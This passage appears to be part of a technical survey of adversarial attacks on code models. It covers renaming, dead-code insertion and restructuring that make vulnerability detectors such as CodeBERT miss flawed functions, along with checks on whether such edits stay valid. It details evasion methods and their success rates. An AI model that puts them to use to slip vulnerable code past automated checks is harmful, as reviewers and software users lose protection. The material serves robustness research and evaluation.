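Even a poor filler model will usually produce something that parses if the tool draws at random. If the tool always takes the top suggestion, its chance stays at *p*. If it goes down the ranked list, the draws are no longer independent, and later suggestions are less likely under the model.

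The formula also assumes that every slot is equally hard. Suppose 60% of draws succeed in half the slots and none succeed in the other half, perhaps because the parser mishandles a nearby macro. The average success rate is still 30%, but at least one of five draws succeeds in only about 49% of slots.

Retries also don't improve the fills that pass. Suppose that 30% of draws parse and a tenth of those change the program's behaviour, as the fill with the misplaced brackets did. However many times the tool retries, a tenth of the fills it accepts will change the behaviour. The search for an adversarial edit can make this worse, because it keeps whichever edit changes the target model's answer, and an edit that alters the program's behaviour may be more likely to do that. The successful edits may therefore be valid less often than the tool's edits overall.

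### How often do CodeBERT's suggestions compile?

The best evidence comes from mutation testing, which evaluates a program's tests by planting small faults, called mutants, in the program and checking whether the tests detect them. A useful mutant changes the program's behaviour, while an adversarial edit is meant to preserve it, but the replacement text for both can come from the same source. *μBERT* (Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2022) masked one token of a Java program at a time, took CodeBERT's five most likely replacements, and discarded those that didn't compile or that repeated the original.

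A parse check would have passed all of CodeBERT's suggestions in the following two examples, including those that don't compile. For the method name in `children.add(c)`, CodeBERT proposed `add`, `addAll`, `push`, `remove` and `added`, but only `push` and `remove` gave new programs that compiled. For the operator in `--i`, it proposed `++` and `--` twice each, differing only in spacing, and `!`. Java's grammar allows `!i`, but the compiler rejects it because `i` is a number.

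A later version, described by Khanfir, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Mutation Testing via Pre-Trained Language Models*, also inserts new conditions. It joins a second condition to an existing one with "and" or "or", then masks its tokens for CodeBERT to fill. It takes the added conditions from elsewhere in the same class or builds them from variables of matching types, which makes type errors less likely before CodeBERT changes anything. It also never masks brackets, semicolons or words such as `if`, but it still needs a compile check at the end.

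Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, measured how often μBERT's mutants compile, using code around 851 real Java bugs. They compared it with tools that follow fixed rules and with tools that use much larger models:

| Tool | Source of the new code | Share that compiles |
|---|---|---|
| PIT | fixed rules | 100% |
| Major | fixed rules | 97% |
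| LLMut | DeepSeek-V3, asked for mutants | 77.6% |
| LLMorpheus | DeepSeek-V3, filling a placeholder | 68.1% |
| μBERT | CodeBERT, filling a masked token | 26.5% |

The paper's text gives μBERT's compilation rate as 22.5% instead of 26.5%, but with either figure, about three quarters of the suggestions didn't compile. PIT's perfect score is partly due to its dropping bad mutants before they are counted. Major's failures illustrate the problem with unreachable code. Java allows `while(true)`, although Wang and colleagues say it rejects such constructs. The compiler reports an error if the loop is followed by a statement that the program can never reach, such as a `return`.

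LLMorpheus is the closest match to μBERT because it also hides a piece of the code and has a model fill the gap. Its much larger model raised the compile rate from about a quarter to two thirds. Wang and colleagues sorted the compile errors in mutants written by GPT models into nine types. The most common were calls to nonexistent methods and damage to the structure of the code. A parser could catch much of the structural damage, but not the calls to nonexistent methods.

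Other tools have done better. *SMART*, the method in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), reached an average of 90.21%. CodeBERT also did far better in *Simulink Mutation Testing using CodeBERT* (2025), where an average of 80% of its mutants compiled. Simulink is a graphical language for engineering models, and the successful replacements included names of a matching type already used elsewhere in the model. So the 26.5% is specific to one tool that replaces many kinds of token in Java. ALERT should do better because it checks that each new name is legal and changes every occurrence. But even renaming can break a program. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) reports that 90.9% of its identifier substitutions still compiled, counting only functions that could be compiled to begin with.

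Code can fail to compile for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined C functions that three language models had written as security fixes, and sorted the compile failures by cause. Malformed C caused 18% to 19% of them. About 64% came from the test setup, such as when a function used types defined in another file of its project. When the researchers allowed the models longer answers, the share of functions that were cut off partway fell by 17 to 30 percentage points, but the compile rate rose by only about one point. The compile rate for isolated functions may therefore mostly measure how much of the surrounding project the tester supplied.

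### NatGVD: fixed rules, checked with Clang

Two attacks on vulnerability detectors report how valid their edits were. One of them, *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025), uses only fixed rules and avoids dead code. It converts between `for` and `while` loops, splits long assignments into steps, swaps the branches of an `if` after negating its condition, and splits or reorders conditions. Before each edit, it checks whether the rule is safe there. For example, it does not change `f() < x` to `x > f()`, because calling `f` might change `x`.

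NatGVD skips any function that Clang can't parse. Rath and colleagues ran Clang on every file they generated from Devign, a set of C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, and all of them compiled. This is a good result for the rules, but it covers only functions that had already passed the filter. The filter may have removed many others, since many isolated functions fail to parse for lack of context.

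Two of the researchers then compared 100 edited files with the originals by hand and found no change in behaviour. If 100 randomly chosen files contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. But they had also designed the rules, so they might have overlooked the same conditions twice. Splitting an assignment is a good place to look for this, because each intermediate result needs a type. If the tool picks too small a type, C cuts off large values, and by default the code still compiles.

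The success measure was the evasion rate, the share of correctly flagged functions that the detector no longer flagged after an edit:

| Detector | Functions from | One rule, one place | All edits tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| ReVeal | Devign | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| ReGVD | Devign | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| UniXcoder | Big-Vul | 7.3% | 13.5% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | 1.8% | 2.1% |

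The first three detectors work on graphs of how a program's statements and values connect. UniXcoder learned partly from syntax trees, and LineVul, which is based on CodeBERT, reads plain text. Rath and colleagues conclude that these edits fool models with graph information more easily. The comparison between UniXcoder and LineVul supports this, since both used functions from the same vulnerability dataset, Big-Vul. The larger gap between these two and the first three could equally come from the change of dataset.

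### AdvCodeGen: a language model carries out the rules

In *AdvCodeGen*, Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 editing rules and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, apply them. Their tool parses a vulnerable C or C++ function, picks a construct such as a loop, and chooses at random among the rules that apply to it. The model receives the function, the rule and an instruction to keep all unit tests passing, and it returns the edited code. Tree-sitter then checks the code for ERROR and MISSING nodes. If the code passes this check but the detector still flags it, the tool tries another rule or prompt, up to a limit. It changes the rule or prompt because the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0, so repeating a prompt would produce much the same output.

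The datasets have no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues measured validity on 160 short C++ problems that do. They applied up to four edits in a row:

| Number of edits | Compiled | Passed the unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

The paper reports that, on average, 97.19% of the programs compiled and 91.88% passed their tests. The first figure is the average of all four rows, but the second is the average of only the last three. Over all four, 93.9% passed. The last row is the most relevant because the attacks use four edits, and in that row 95.6% compiled and 93.1% passed. The second row is the best example of what a compile check misses, since 157 programs compiled but ten of them failed their tests.

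Some of these failures may come from the rules themselves. In the paper's table of examples, one rule turns `if (c) A; else B;` into a `switch` that runs `A` when `c` is 1 and `B` otherwise. C treats any nonzero number as true, so if `c` is 3, the original runs `A` and the new version runs `B`. Another rule adds an empty `case 0` above `case 1` in a `switch`. C continues into the next case unless it reaches a `break`, so the code for 1 now runs for 0 as well. Both results parse and compile. The language model may apply the rules more carefully than the examples suggest, but the tool's own checks don't require it to.

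AdvCodeGen made the detectors miss an average of 51.18% of the vulnerable functions across six models and two datasets. The averages for ALERT, CARROT and two other methods were between 11% and 17%. Its highest rate was 81.51%, against StarCoder2 on Big-Vul. ALERT did better than AdvCodeGen against GraphCodeBERT on both datasets. On Big-Vul, ALERT's rate was 52.07% and AdvCodeGen's was 14.37%. The result for CodeBERT on Devign is unclear because the paper gives it as 29.15% in one table and 18.88% in another. The overall average matches the lower figure.

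The short problems broke in 7% of cases after four edits. If real functions break about as often, broken programs can't account for success rates this high. But real functions are longer and depend on more outside code, so they may break more often. An edit that breaks a function might also remove its vulnerability, in which case a detector is right to stop flagging it.

It is less clear that the rules themselves cause the evasion. In NatGVD's tests, converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop never fooled LineVul. When Jung and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make the same conversion once, it fooled a CodeBERT detector 65.09% of the time. Even adding redundant brackets fooled that detector 49.64% of the time. Both detectors are based on CodeBERT and both experiments used Big-Vul, although the two teams trained the detectors and filtered the data differently. The most likely explanation is that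 GPT-4o-mini rewrites more than the rule requires, since it returns the function as new text and can change spacing, comments or other lines. Two other results fit this explanation. When Jung and colleagues applied the same 19 rules with an ordinary program, the lengths of the edited functions varied less. When they asked the model to transform the code without giving it a rule or a goal, the average success rate was 33.94%, compared with 30.21% when they explicitly asked it to evade detection.

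### What tests, reviewers and proofs add

Unit tests catch the worst of the errors so far. One call to `total([3, 8], 5)` exposes both the misplaced brackets and the stray `yield`. Mutation testing measures how much tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that 32.3% of the μBERT mutants that compiled made no test fail. A few of these presumably behave like the original program. When the researchers checked samples from other tools by hand, they put the share of such mutants at 2.0% for Major and 3.1% for GPT-4o. Most of the undetected changes were therefore probably real faults, so a pass rate of 93% is better read as an upper limit on how many programs kept their behaviour.

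Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a fault can survive the tests. Changing `<` to `<=` in `total` illustrates all of them:

- The tests never run the changed code, as with `total([], 5)`.
- They run it, but it makes no difference to the program's state, as with `total([3, 8], 5)`.
- The state changes, but the test doesn't look closely enough. `total([3, 5], 5)` now returns 8 instead of 3, and a test that only asks for a positive number will pass.

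A tester can improve the odds of catching an adversarial edit by choosing inputs that reach the edited lines and comparing the full outputs with those of the original program.

A reviewer can notice cases that the tests don't cover, such as a condition that might equal 3. Manual review is slow, so reviewers check only a sample. Wang and colleagues judged equivalence by hand, using enough mutants from each tool for a margin of error of ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a careless tool from a careful one, but not an error rate of 1% from one of 5%. The result is more convincing when the reviewers work separately and didn't write the rules.

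Only a proof covers every input. No method can determine whether two programs are equivalent in every case, but many pairs are easy to check. Jung and colleagues suggest adding symbolic execution to AdvCodeGen in the future. This technique runs both versions with unknowns instead of actual numbers and uses a solver to search for values that make the results differ. For `price < limit` and `price <= limit`, the solver finds values where `price` equals `limit`. For `price < limit` and `limit > price`, it finds that no such values exist. Loops are harder because the tool usually follows them for a fixed number of iterations. It might prove that two versions of `total` agree on all lists of up to ten prices, but not on longer lists.

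For renames and dead code in C, mutation testers already use a proof that takes less work. They compile both versions with optimisation on and debugging information off, then compare the machine code. Compilation discards the names of local variables, and the optimiser removes dead branches such as `if (0 && (limit))`. Identical machine code proves that the programs behave identically when run, but a difference doesn't prove that they behave differently, because the compiler may have arranged equivalent code in another way. Inserting a line above a C `assert` can be enough to change the machine code, because `assert` records its line number.

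## Can the grammar be enforced while the slot is being filled?

Constrained decoding checks the grammar while the slot is being filled. Before the model chooses a token, the tool checks whether each candidate could still lead to a grammatical program. If a candidate couldn't, the tool sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. A tool that parses only after filling the slot can't detect a bad token until the whole fill is finished.

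Call the text before the slot *L*, the text after it *R*, and the set of all grammatical programs $\mathcal{L}$. A finished fill *w* is legal if

$$L\,w\,R \in \mathcal{L}$$

While the fill is still growing, the tool has only its first part, *u*. It can keep *u* if some further text *v* would complete the program:

$$\text{there is a } v \text{ such that } L\,u\,v\,R \in \mathcal{L}$$

The model may stop only when $L\,u\,R$ is itself a program.

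Take this template, inserted into `total` just before its last line:

```python
    if False and ([MASK]):
        result = 0
```

Here *L* ends with the opening bracket and *R* starts with the closing one. Whether a token is legal at the start of the slot depends on how much the slot can hold:

| Token | Slot holds one token | Slot holds any number |
|---|---|---|
| `limit` | legal | legal |
| `limits` | legal, though no such variable exists | legal |
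| `yield` | legal, though `total` becomes a generator | legal |
| `not` | illegal | legal, as in `not limit` |
| `)` | illegal | legal, as in `) or (limit` |
| `<` | illegal | illegal |

A left-to-right generator could accept `not` because it can write the rest later, but in a one-token slot *R* follows immediately and leaves no room for the rest.

### Parsing towards the text on the right

After reading *L*, a parser can determine which tokens may come next, but it can't start again at *R*, because no program begins with `):`. The simplest solution is to join *L*, the fill so far and *R*, and parse the result after every token. This shows when the fill may stop, but not whether an unfinished fill can still be completed so that the whole program parses.

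Melcer, Fulton and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Fill-in-the-Middle Code Language Models*, solve this with a quotient, the set of all texts that become a program when *R* follows them:

$$\mathcal{L}/R = \{\, l : l\,R \in \mathcal{L} \,\}$$

For a context-free language, this set has a grammar of its own. To find it, they extend Earley's algorithm, a parsing method that records which grammar rules it has started and how much of each is still missing. They reverse both the grammar and *R*, so the parser reads *R* from its end. The unfinished rules describe what the earlier text has to supply. In the template, for example, the closing bracket needs an opening one, and the colon needs an `if` or something similar. An ordinary left-to-right parser can then use the new grammar to check *L* and the growing fill.

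Real code makes this harder because *R* may begin in the middle of a word. If the cut falls inside `result`, *R* might start with `ult`, which could be the end of many names. The parser therefore follows several possibilities at once, with a median of five starting points in the experiments. Python's indentation adds another unknown. In the original `total`, the line `return result` closes two blocks if the text before it ends inside the `if`, but only one if it ends inside the loop. Melcer and colleagues allow for any number of closed blocks, so their method occasionally accepts a program that Python rejects.

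They tested the method on 95,390 gaps cut from Python files, with a small code model called SantaCoder as the filler:

| Method | Share that parses |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 68.5% |
| No constraint, with an ordinary parser choosing where to stop | 94.6% |
| Constrained decoding | 95.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from stopping in the right place, which doesn't require a quotient. Constrained decoding still failed on 4,725 gaps, and in all but 29 of them the model never connected its text to *R* before the cutoff. For instance, it might keep writing import statements, since each one is legal under the grammar.

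The ordinary parser is also faster when fills are short. It parses the whole file again after each token, which takes longer as the file grows, while the quotient parser does most of its work once, at the start. In the prototype, the quotient parser needed about a thousand generated tokens to make up the time spent on that initial work, even in large files, and a slot in an adversarial template usually needs only a few tokens.

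Constrained decoding also lets the fill close the template's bracket early, as the row for `)` shows. Melcer and colleagues call this context escape and leave it for future work. Requiring the fill to be a single expression, as the subtree check does, would prevent it.

### Filling several slots at once

Diffusion language models work much like the masked models in earlier attacks, but they write whole passages. They start with a row of masks and fill them over several rounds, in any order. A tool that constrains their output has to check text with gaps in many places.

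*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) treats the fixed pieces as a pattern that matches any text containing those pieces in the same order, with anything in between. A finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads, can recognise every text that fits the pattern. The remaining question is whether any of those texts is also grammatical.

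A standard construction combines the automaton with the grammar. For each grammar symbol *A* and each pair of states *p* and *r*, it creates a symbol $A_{p,r}$, which stands for text that *A* can produce and that takes the automaton from *p* to *r*. A rule $A \to B\,C$ then becomes, for every state *q* in between,

$$A_{p,r} \to B_{p,q}\; C_{q,r}$$

If the combined start symbol can produce any text, the gaps can be filled legally. Otherwise, the tool rejects the latest token. This would catch the mismatched brackets in `total([3, 8), 5)`, whichever bracket the model chose first. The number of rules can grow with the cube of the number of states, so Mündler and colleagues build only the parts their search reaches.

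They cut one to three pieces out of short C++ functions and had five models fill the gaps. If the model got stuck, the tool could take a legal filling straight from the grammar, without regard to the model's probabilities. These are averages over the five models:

| Gaps | Parses, no constraint | Parses, constrained | Parses, with help from the grammar | Passes tests, no constraint | Passes tests, with help from the grammar |
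|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 96.0% | 99.5% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 81.3% | 96.7% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 29.3% | 60.8% | 91.1% | 9.1% | 11.8% |

With three gaps, the method tripled the share of functions that parsed, but only about one in eight passed its tests. Those tests check whether the function solves its task, which dead code in an adversarial edit doesn't need to do. The researchers also had to ban multi-line comments inside functions, because a model could otherwise write broken code and make it legal by wrapping it in comment marks.

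The median time per token rose by 67% with one gap and by 205% with three. For diffusion models, which wrote entire outputs, the median increase was 30%.

The method assumes that a gap can hold any number of tokens, but a mask holds exactly one. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C loop that starts with `for (`, followed by one mask and a closing bracket. One mask usually can't hold the two semicolons the loop needs, but the method accepts the closing bracket anyway. Mündler and colleagues attribute most of their remaining syntax errors to this assumption. Counting the masks would fix the problem, but they found that it made the automaton too large to be practical.

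*Lookahead-Then-Verify* instead tries out some fillings. When the model proposes a token, the tool fills the masks before the last written token ten times, using the model's own predictions. It accepts the proposal if at least one result can be completed as a legal program. This can reject a good token by chance, but rarely does. In a trial on partly masked C++ code that had a legal filling, ten samples included one about 98% of the time. With the Dream model, 96.0% of C++ outputs parsed, compared with 87.6% for the automaton method and 76.2% without constraints. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra running time as negligible.

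### Adding types to the constraint

A context-free grammar can't rule out `limits`, because whether a name is legal depends on earlier declarations. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) adds this check for a large part of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. Its parser tracks the variables in scope and the type of each expression, and it accepts a token only if the code can still be completed into a well-typed program.

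Suppose the code so far ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. A grammar would accept a closing bracket here. The type-aware parser instead searches the operations available on a number, finds that `.toString()` produces a string, and allows the model to continue that way.

For this kind of code, enforcing types helps far more programs compile than enforcing syntax does. On one benchmark, six models wrote 292 programs that didn't compile. Fixing every syntax error would have made 33 of them compile, while type constraints did so for 198. Some of that gain may come from trying again, because the researchers used the constraints only on programs that had failed without them. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% of its previous value when the models wrote code from a description.

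The median running time rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other. The tool limits the increase by checking only the token the model picks. With one small model, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. When the researchers checked every token in the vocabulary at each step, every task exceeded the five-minute limit.

The method works only from left to right, so a template with fixed text after the slot would also need something like Melcer's quotient. Combining the two would be worthwhile for languages such as Java, where most of CodeBERT's suggestions in mutation testing failed to compile.

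### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking illegal tokens at each step changes the relative probabilities of the legal outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely under the model. The grammar accepts every string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. That leaves 17 legal strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But both first digits are legal, so the masked model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

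To avoid this, the tool has to weight each token by its prospects. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact formula for the next token *t* after the text *y*:

$$P(t \mid y, \text{legal}) = P(t \mid y)\cdot\frac{h(yt)}{h(y)}$$

Here *h* is the chance that the model would produce a legal output if it continued without constraints. In the example, *h* is 17/32 at the start and 1/16 after a 0. The probability of starting with 0 should therefore be 1/2 × (1/16) ÷ (17/32), which is 1/17. Ordinary masking depends only on whether *h* is zero.

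The closing bracket in the template may behave like that first 0. It is a legal start, but the model may have few plausible ways to continue from it, and the mask will then force an odd continuation. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that masking can produce outputs that are grammatical but very unlikely under the model. This threatens an adversarial edit's naturalness more than its validity.

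Calculating *h* exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so Park's method estimates it from earlier outputs. Park and colleagues report that the results often have a higher likelihood than those of plain masking. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that the method depends on a varied enough set of past samples. A tool that fills each slot only a few times would collect few of them.

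Other proposals try to make the mask intervene less. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write an unconstrained draft first, then gives it the draft as context, which can raise the probability of legal tokens. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of the whole output.

### Masking compared with retrying

Rejecting a finished fill and drawing a new one avoids this distortion if the draws are independent, because legal fills keep their relative probabilities. When the slot holds a single token, masking and retrying give the same distribution, though retrying may run out of attempts.

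For longer outputs, the experiments in *Lookahead-Then-Verify* allow a direct comparison. They record how often at least one of ten unconstrained attempts parsed, which is how often a tool with ten tries would succeed. These are the results for whole C++ functions:

| Model | One attempt | Best of ten attempts | One constrained attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 74.2% | 95.6% | 90.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 78.2% | 94.8% | 91.3% |
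| Dream-7B | 76.2% | 81.1% | 96.0% |
| DiffuCoder-7B | 79.9% | 81.7% | 97.0% |

Retrying worked better for the two LLaDA models, though it took up to ten times as much generation. It hardly helped Dream and DiffuCoder, probably because they produced much the same output each time. All four ran at a low temperature, which reduces variety. Masking is therefore most useful when the filler model keeps repeating its mistakes, or when so many slots must fit together that a complete legal fill is rare.

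No published adversarial method for code seems to enforce the grammar while filling its slots. GraphCodeAttack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, parses the program after filling it. Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack restricts replacements by token class. Because the slots are so short, checking the parse and retrying a few times takes little compute, so attackers have had little reason to build anything more elaborate. A tool that enforced the grammar during filling would still need separate checks on behaviour, because the grammar allows fills that change it, such as `yield`.

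## How easily do valid edits mislead code models?

A search for misleading edits can change almost every correct answer of a small model such as CodeBERT, or almost none, depending on the test programs and how researchers count successful attacks. Large language models and coding agents have mostly lost less accuracy in recent tests, but those tests applied edits at random instead of searching for the most damaging ones.

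Results vary widely even for one attack on one model. The table shows ALERT's success rates against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction. The figures come from ALERT's own paper, the HogVul experiments by Yang and colleagues (not the ALERT researchers), and a 2023 comparison of five attacks, *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*.

| Functions | Experiments | ALERT's success rate |
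|---|---|---|
| Devign (C) | ALERT | 53.62% |
| Devign (C) | HogVul | 78.35% |
| Big-Vul (C and C++) | HogVul | 56.02% |
| DiverseVul (C and C++) | HogVul | 44.89% |
| OWASP (Java) | 2023 comparison | 4.23% |
| Juliet (Java) | 2023 comparison | 0.14% |

### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate excludes programs that the model got wrong before the edit, but a weak model can still be very easy to attack. CodeBERT was right on 98.70% of the OWASP functions but, in the ALERT experiments, on only 63.76% of the Devign functions. With two labels, 64% isn't far above random guessing, so many of the model's correct predictions probably had low confidence, and a small edit could change them.

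One of HogVul's results is consistent with this. Its edits changed 90% of GraphCodeBERT's correct answers on Big-Vul, although they lowered the model's confidence by only 0.18 on average. With two labels, an answer flips when the model's confidence in it drops below 0.5, so its confidence in the answers that flipped can't have averaged much more than 0.7 before the edits.

The number of queries matters because each one is another chance to find an edit that changes the model's answer. Suppose that each harmless edit has a 0.2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A search that tries 1,500 edits would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or 95%. So a model can give the same answer after nearly all harmless edits and still have a very high attack success rate.

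The success rate also depends on how much of the code the attack may change. In the 2023 comparison, MHM fooled a CodeBERT clone detector 16% of the time when it could replace one name in a `for` loop, and 26% of the time when it could replace three. With no such limit, it succeeded 47% of the time.

Some reported successes may also be invalid. Take 100 programs that a model classifies correctly, and suppose that an attack changes the answer on 90 of them. If a check of those 90 edits finds that only 60% preserve the program's behaviour, the attack has demonstrated 54 real errors:

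$$\text{confirmed rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \text{share of successful edits that are valid} = 0.90 \times 0.60 = 0.54$$

The share must be calculated from the successful edits, because these may be invalid more often than the rest. The 54% is also a minimum, because on the other 36 programs the search stopped when it found an invalid edit and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

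The same correction applies roughly to CodeAttack. Its success rate was 89.3% when CodeT5 translated C# to Java, but annotators found only 70% of the edited C# programs syntactically correct. If their small sample was typical, about 63% of the attacks succeeded with code that parses, and fewer succeeded with code that also behaves like the original.

Even renaming can change how a program behaves. In *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) give a Java example in which ALERT changed CodeBERT's answer by renaming `serialVersionUID` to `a56565` and `param` to `escapeHtml`. They describe the edit as preserving the program's semantics, but the first rename can stop a program from reading its own old data, because Java looks for a field called exactly `serialVersionUID` when it loads saved objects. The second rename is misleading because `escapeHtml` sounds like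 a function that makes text safe to show on a web page, but here it names a variable.

For summarisation, several studies count an attack as successful when the BLEU-4 score falls to zero, on the assumption that the new summary then has nothing in common with the reference. But BLEU-4 is based on shared runs of up to four words, so a correct summary can score very badly, and a counted success may be a change of wording instead of a mistake. For example, the reference "Returns the sum of the prices below the limit" and the model's summary "Adds up all prices under a limit" share no run of even two words.

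### Five attacks compared in 2023

The 2023 comparison ran five black-box attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, a model with both an encoder and a decoder. The tasks were clone detection, vulnerability prediction and summarisation, with 4,000 test programs for each, and the experiments took over 100 million queries. These are averages over the nine combinations of model and task:

| Attack | Kind of edit | Success rate | Queries | Minutes per program |
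|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random new names, kept or dropped by a probability rule | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.4 |
| WIR-Random | random new names, most influential variable first | 38.77% | 213 | 0.5 |
| ACCENT | new names with similar embeddings | 36.40% | 160 | 2.8 |
| ALERT | names from a filler model | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.3 |
| StyleTransfer | up to 500 restructured versions | 12.12% | 446 | 14.7 |

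Random names were the most effective at misleading the models, but they also changed how the code looked the most. MHM and WIR-Random changed the most names and produced the programs least similar to the originals, while ALERT and ACCENT stayed closest. The researchers measured these changes automatically, by counting changed names and characters and comparing embeddings, so the results don't show what programmers would think of the edits.

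The paper also concludes that attacks with higher success rates usually need more queries. The averages don't support this very well, since ALERT used the most queries but had only the fourth-highest success rate, while WIR-Random came second with about a ninth as many queries. The number of queries doesn't determine the running time either, since StyleTransfer spent most of its 15 minutes rewriting code.

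Restructuring hardly affected clone detection, where StyleTransfer succeeded less than 1% of the time against each of the three models. The researchers suggest that clone detectors learn to ignore such changes because their training data contains many pairs that differ in this way. If so, a model's weak points depend partly on what its training data covers.

Summarisation was the easiest task to attack, with an average success rate of 52%, compared with 24% for clone detection and 23% for vulnerability prediction. The zero-BLEU criterion may account for part of this difference. The position of the names matters too. When MHM could replace only one name, chosen from the method's own name and its parameters, it succeeded against CodeBERT 61% of the time, rising to 89% with three names. A method's name often describes what the method does, so a person summarising the code quickly would rely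 on it too.

The researchers used these findings to build BeamAttack, which starts by changing names in the most sensitive kinds of statement and keeps several partly edited versions of a program at once. Like ALERT, it gets replacement names from a filler model. Over 18 experiments, its success rate averaged about a fifth higher than ALERT's, with 12% fewer queries. But on the Java functions of Juliet, a collection of test cases with known flaws, it succeeded only 0.17% of the time against CodeBERT and 1.09% against PLBART.

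### Searching over names and structure together

HogVul combines renaming with changes to a program's structure. It uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method that updates many candidate solutions, called particles, in parallel. Each particle is a version of the program with its own set of new names. Its next change depends on the direction it was already moving in, the best names it has had so far, and the best names any particle has had. For example, if one particle has renamed `copied` to `read_bytes` but another got a better result with `total_read`, the first becomes more likely to switch to `total_read`.

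A second search changes the structure, for example by turning `while (1)` into `for (;;)`. It chooses what to change partly by how often each kind of structure occurs, with extra weight for loops and conditions. If one search stops making progress, HogVul switches to the other, which continues from the best program either has found.

Yang and colleagues tested HogVul on vulnerability detectors built from CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, using three datasets. Its success rates ranged from 75.29%, against CodeBERT on Big-Vul, to 97.28%, against CodeT5 on Devign. The average was about 87%, compared with 61% for ALERT and 62% for DIP, which inserts dead code. The paper's headline gain of 26 points is over the average of these two methods. The average gain over the better of the two in each case is about 17 points.

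The paper's stated goal includes producing code that still compiles and behaves the same. But the main text doesn't report how many successful edits met that condition, so the rates are best read as upper limits.

*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, from September 2026, checks its edits much more thoroughly. Its method, Strike, inserts dead code, rewrites loops and conditions, reorders independent statements, and renames variables and functions, in that order, stopping as soon as the target model's answer changes. For the first three steps, a language model, OpenChat-3.5, writes ten versions of each block of code. Strike discards versions that don't parse and tries the ones most similar to the original.

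Here are Strike's average success rates against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, with those of the best competing method:

| Task | Strike | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 35.5% | 24.6% (CODA) |
| Vulnerability prediction | 98.5% | 93.3% (CODA) |
| Summarisation | 73.5% | 48.4% (ALERT) |

CODA borrows structures and names from programs with the opposite label. Against CodeBERT, Strike used an average of 1,505 queries for vulnerability prediction, 906 for clone detection and 155 for summarisation.

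Names still matter more than structure. Averaged over the three tasks, Strike's success rate against CodeBERT was 77%. It fell to 63% without the structural edits and to 29% without renaming.

Strike counts an attack as successful only if the final program passes static checks, which examine the code without running it. The checks detect missed occurrences and name clashes after a rename, and they reject inserted code that calls functions or assigns to existing variables. The pass rates were 99.58% for renaming, 98.72% for dead code, 97.91% for reordering and 92.64% for rewritten loops and conditions.

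The researchers say these checks don't prove equivalence. For example, the reordering check keeps statements in order if one uses a variable that another sets. As described, it would let two print statements swap places, which would change the order of the program's output.

For vulnerability prediction, the researchers also ran the code. They put each edited function back into its full program and compared the result with the original. A vulnerable function had to fail in the same way as before, and a safe one had to finish normally with the same output. This gave a usable result for about 88% of the functions. On these, the success rate against CodeBERT was 98.82%, or 97.57% after excluding edits that changed the result. Even if every attack on the remaining functions had failed, the overall rate would be 86%.

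But the paper says that its functions come from Juliet's C programs, and two of its figures are identical, without explanation, to those for the FFmpeg and Qemu functions in the ALERT experiments. Its training, validation and test sets total 27,318 functions, and CodeBERT is right on 63.76% of the test functions. The execution test uses the same numbers, since 63.76% of the 2,732 test functions is 1,742, the number that the paper lists as eligible. Functions from FFmpeg and Qemu couldn't be put back into Juliet programs, so unless the match is a coincidence, either the dataset figures or the execution results must be wrong.

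### Compressed models

Companies often shrink a model before using it, to save memory and time. Awal and colleagues tested three ways to do this. Pruning removes the less important weights, quantization stores the weights with less precision, and distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the large model's outputs. Earlier work had used distillation to shrink CodeBERT from 476 MB to 3 MB.

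One study used ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random to attack the full and compressed versions of CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, on the same three tasks as the 2023 comparison. On unedited code, the compressed models did about as well as the originals. Under attack, all three kinds of compression made the models less robust, and distillation did the most damage. The distillation method works only for models of CodeBERT's type, so the distillation result may not apply to CodeGPT and PLBART.

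A likely reason is that the compressed model is trained to match the large model on ordinary programs, not on ones with odd identifier names. Testing the large model doesn't show how robust the compressed one is, even if the two are equally accurate.

### Coding agents

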